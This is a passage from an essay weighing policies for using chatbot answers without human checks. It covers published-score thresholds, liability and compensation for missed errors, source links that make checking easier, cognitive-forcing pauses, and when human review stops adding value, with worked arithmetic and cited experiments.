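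The rule must therefore specify who is liable for a false pass. Kelly says explicitly that his scheme does not define liability. Konrad and colleagues insist that final responsibility stays with named institutions, not with the metric. As an example of how publishing results can fall short, they cite New York City, where employers must publish a summary of a bias audit before they use an automated hiring tool, but rejected applicants have no meaningful way to appeal.

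One solution would be to make the organisation that saves time by skipping the check compensate people for the errors it misses. If 1.5% of answers are wrong and each error causes a loss of $400, the organisation would pay an average of $6 per answer. If a check would cost less than that and catch nearly all the errors, the organisation would have a reason to check even when the threshold doesn't require it to. The objection is therefore decisive against a threshold that excuses everyone who follows it, but not against one that comes with a duty to compensate.

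### Advice without a right answer

A score can't measure the accuracy of advice on whether to settle a claim or go to a hearing when reasonable lawyers would disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues would look at whether people achieved what they wanted, but the result might take months to emerge and depend on much besides the advice. Konrad and colleagues accept that some domains have no suitable way to verify outputs. They would not allow autonomous use in those domains but would let a named person use the system as an aid.

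The gate could adopt the same rule by treating unscored advice as below the threshold. The chatbot's letter might then have scores for the filing date and the sum owed, but none for the recommendation to settle. The worker would have to discuss the recommendation with a lawyer or a union adviser, who would give a second opinion rather than check a fact. However, high scores for the two facts could make the recommendation seem more reliable than it is.

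A published-score threshold would not cover much of what people ask chatbots for, including career advice and comfort after a bereavement. This limits what the threshold can achieve, but it isn't a reason to leave answers about filing deadlines unscored.

### Always checking, and making checks easier

A simpler rule would be to check every consequential output, whatever its score. It needs no testing body and leaves no doubt about who should have checked. The two rules are nearly the same for the highest stakes, because few scores would reach 0.997. They differ for moderate-stakes decisions, where an error might waste a few hours. Checking 1,000 such answers at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, and people who don't have that time will either leave the answers unused or quietly skip the checks.

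Carson and colleagues recommend "hopeful skepticism", which means using AI while staying alert to its errors and biases. Stanton and Jensen describe experiments that suggest distrust can improve thinking. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them and proposed other sequences to test the guess. Most people guess "add two" and test only sequences that fit that guess, although the real rule is only that the numbers increase. Participants who were less trusting by nature, or whom the researchers had primed to be distrustful, were more likely to try sequences that broke their own rule.

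But thinking of another sequence takes seconds, while finding the right statute takes several minutes. In the study of PaperTrail, people trusted the model less but relied on its text as much as before. Scepticism probably helps most when acting on it takes little effort.

An alternative to a threshold is to make checks easier, for example by linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it. Suppose a chatbot is right 97% of the time and an error would lose the user 100 minutes. A check that finds 90% of errors would then save 2.7 minutes on average, so it would be worth doing only if it took less time than that. If the links cut the check from five minutes to two, the best policy would change from checking nothing to checking everything, and the user would not need a score to decide which answers to check.

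Displaying sources isn't always enough, as most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link. A more detailed display can also introduce new errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues used a language model to extract claims from scientific papers, and an extraction mistake could make an unsupported claim look supported. Making answers easier to check is still the most attractive alternative to a threshold, because it makes any checking rule less burdensome and doesn't depend on a score, though it can't help with questions that have no good source.

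### Adding a pause or asking for the user's own answer

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they can follow an AI's advice, for instance by adding a delay or requiring them to give their own answer first. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend it and cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that it can reduce overreliance.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment on disclaimers and highlights. Participants answered a question, saw a language model's advice with one of three interventions or none, and then answered again. The interventions reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the model in general, so they also followed less of its good advice. Only a disclaimer about reliance made people better at following the right advice and rejecting the wrong. Participants' confidence also rose more when they made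 the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model than when they made the right one.

A general fall in reliance does more harm as models improve. Let *p* be the chance that the model is right, and suppose a pause makes people reject an extra share *a* of its wrong answers and an extra share *b* of its right ones. If each rejection turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, the pause improves accuracy only when

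(1 − *p*)*a* > *pb*

When the model is right half the time, *a* only has to be larger than *b*, but when it is right 97% of the time, *a* has to be more than 32 times as large as *b*. This assumes that people who reject an answer go with their own guess. If they use the pause to check the statute instead, they lose only the few minutes it takes to confirm a right answer they had rejected. A delay should therefore come with a source to check the answer against.

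Asking for the user's own answer first may also help her choose what to check, because she can focus on the questions where she and the model disagree. Suppose she is right 60% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, they would agree 58% of the time, and about 93% of their shared answers would be right. If each question had ten equally tempting wrong answers, more than 99% of their shared answers would be right. But Shaw and Nave's puzzles had one wrong answer that tempted many people, and on such questions agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

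Bo, Wan and Anderson's participants all answered before seeing the model's answer, including those who saw no intervention, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helps. Answering first may also keep a professional's skills in practice, but it is of little use to the dismissed worker, who can only guess at the deadline.

### Relying more freely as models improve

Some people argue that checking will become pointless as models outperform the people who review them. Palod and colleagues' experiment on science problems gives this view some support. If a model were right 90% of the time and reviewers behaved like the participants who saw only a model's answers, they would reject about 46 wrong answers and 356 right ones in every 1,000. An organisation would do better to skip such a review.

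Those reviewers had no way to verify the outputs, though. A clerk can notice that the tribunal's website gives a different deadline without knowing more law than the model. Ibrahim and colleagues add that human oversight should continue for legal and social reasons. They also argue that better models make errors harder to detect. That is a stronger argument against relying on unaided reviewers than against relying on the model, because a reviewer who can't detect an error can't correct it.

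A threshold based on the stakes would also let people rely more freely on better models, provided the improvement extends to the kind of task they care about. At 97% accuracy, a user may skip the five-minute check if an error would lose them less than about three hours. At 99.9%, that limit rises to more than 90 hours.

### Findings that would change the argument

Much of the disagreement about using high-scoring answers unchecked depends on how many errors people would notice without a threshold. Let *s* be the share of errors that score below the threshold, *k* the share of required checks that people do, and *d* the chance that a check finds an error. The threshold catches a share *skd* of all errors. Suppose people would otherwise catch a share *g* by glancing at every answer. If they stop glancing at answers that score above the threshold, it catches more errors only if *skd* > *g*.

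In the earlier example of a semantic-entropy gate, *s* was 0.62 and *d* was 0.9. If glancing catches 40% of errors, the gate catches more only if people do at least 72% of the required checks. An office could measure these quantities by planting a few known errors in routine work, with and without the gate, and removing them before anyone acts on them. Supporters should abandon the gate where it catches fewer errors and the time it saves doesn't make up for the loss. Opponents who fear complacency should reconsider if the gate still catches more errors after several months.

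An independent body could more easily test whether published scores stay reliable once developers tune their models to raise them. It could audit real answers that passed the threshold and compare their error rate with the published one. If the two rates stayed close through several model updates, the objection about gaming would be much weaker. If the real rate were regularly two or three times higher, even in narrow domains, people should not use published scores to skip checks.

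The choice between a score threshold and easier checks depends largely on how long checking takes. Researchers could give some offices a trust score, some a direct link to the relevant passage, and some both, then count the remaining errors and the minutes spent. If the offices with links checked nearly every answer in a minute or two each and missed few errors, the score would add little. If they left most links unopened, as Kim and colleagues' participants did, the case for a required check would be stronger.

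People who want to rely on models without review should look for trials in which reviewers have good sources and authority to overrule the model. If the reviewed answers are no more accurate than the model's own, the review is wasted work, and if they are less accurate, it is harmful. If reviewers correct many more answers than they make wrong, the model isn't yet good enough to be used without review. A trial on filing deadlines would need thousands of answers, because at an error rate of 0.28%, 1,000 answers would contain only about three errors.
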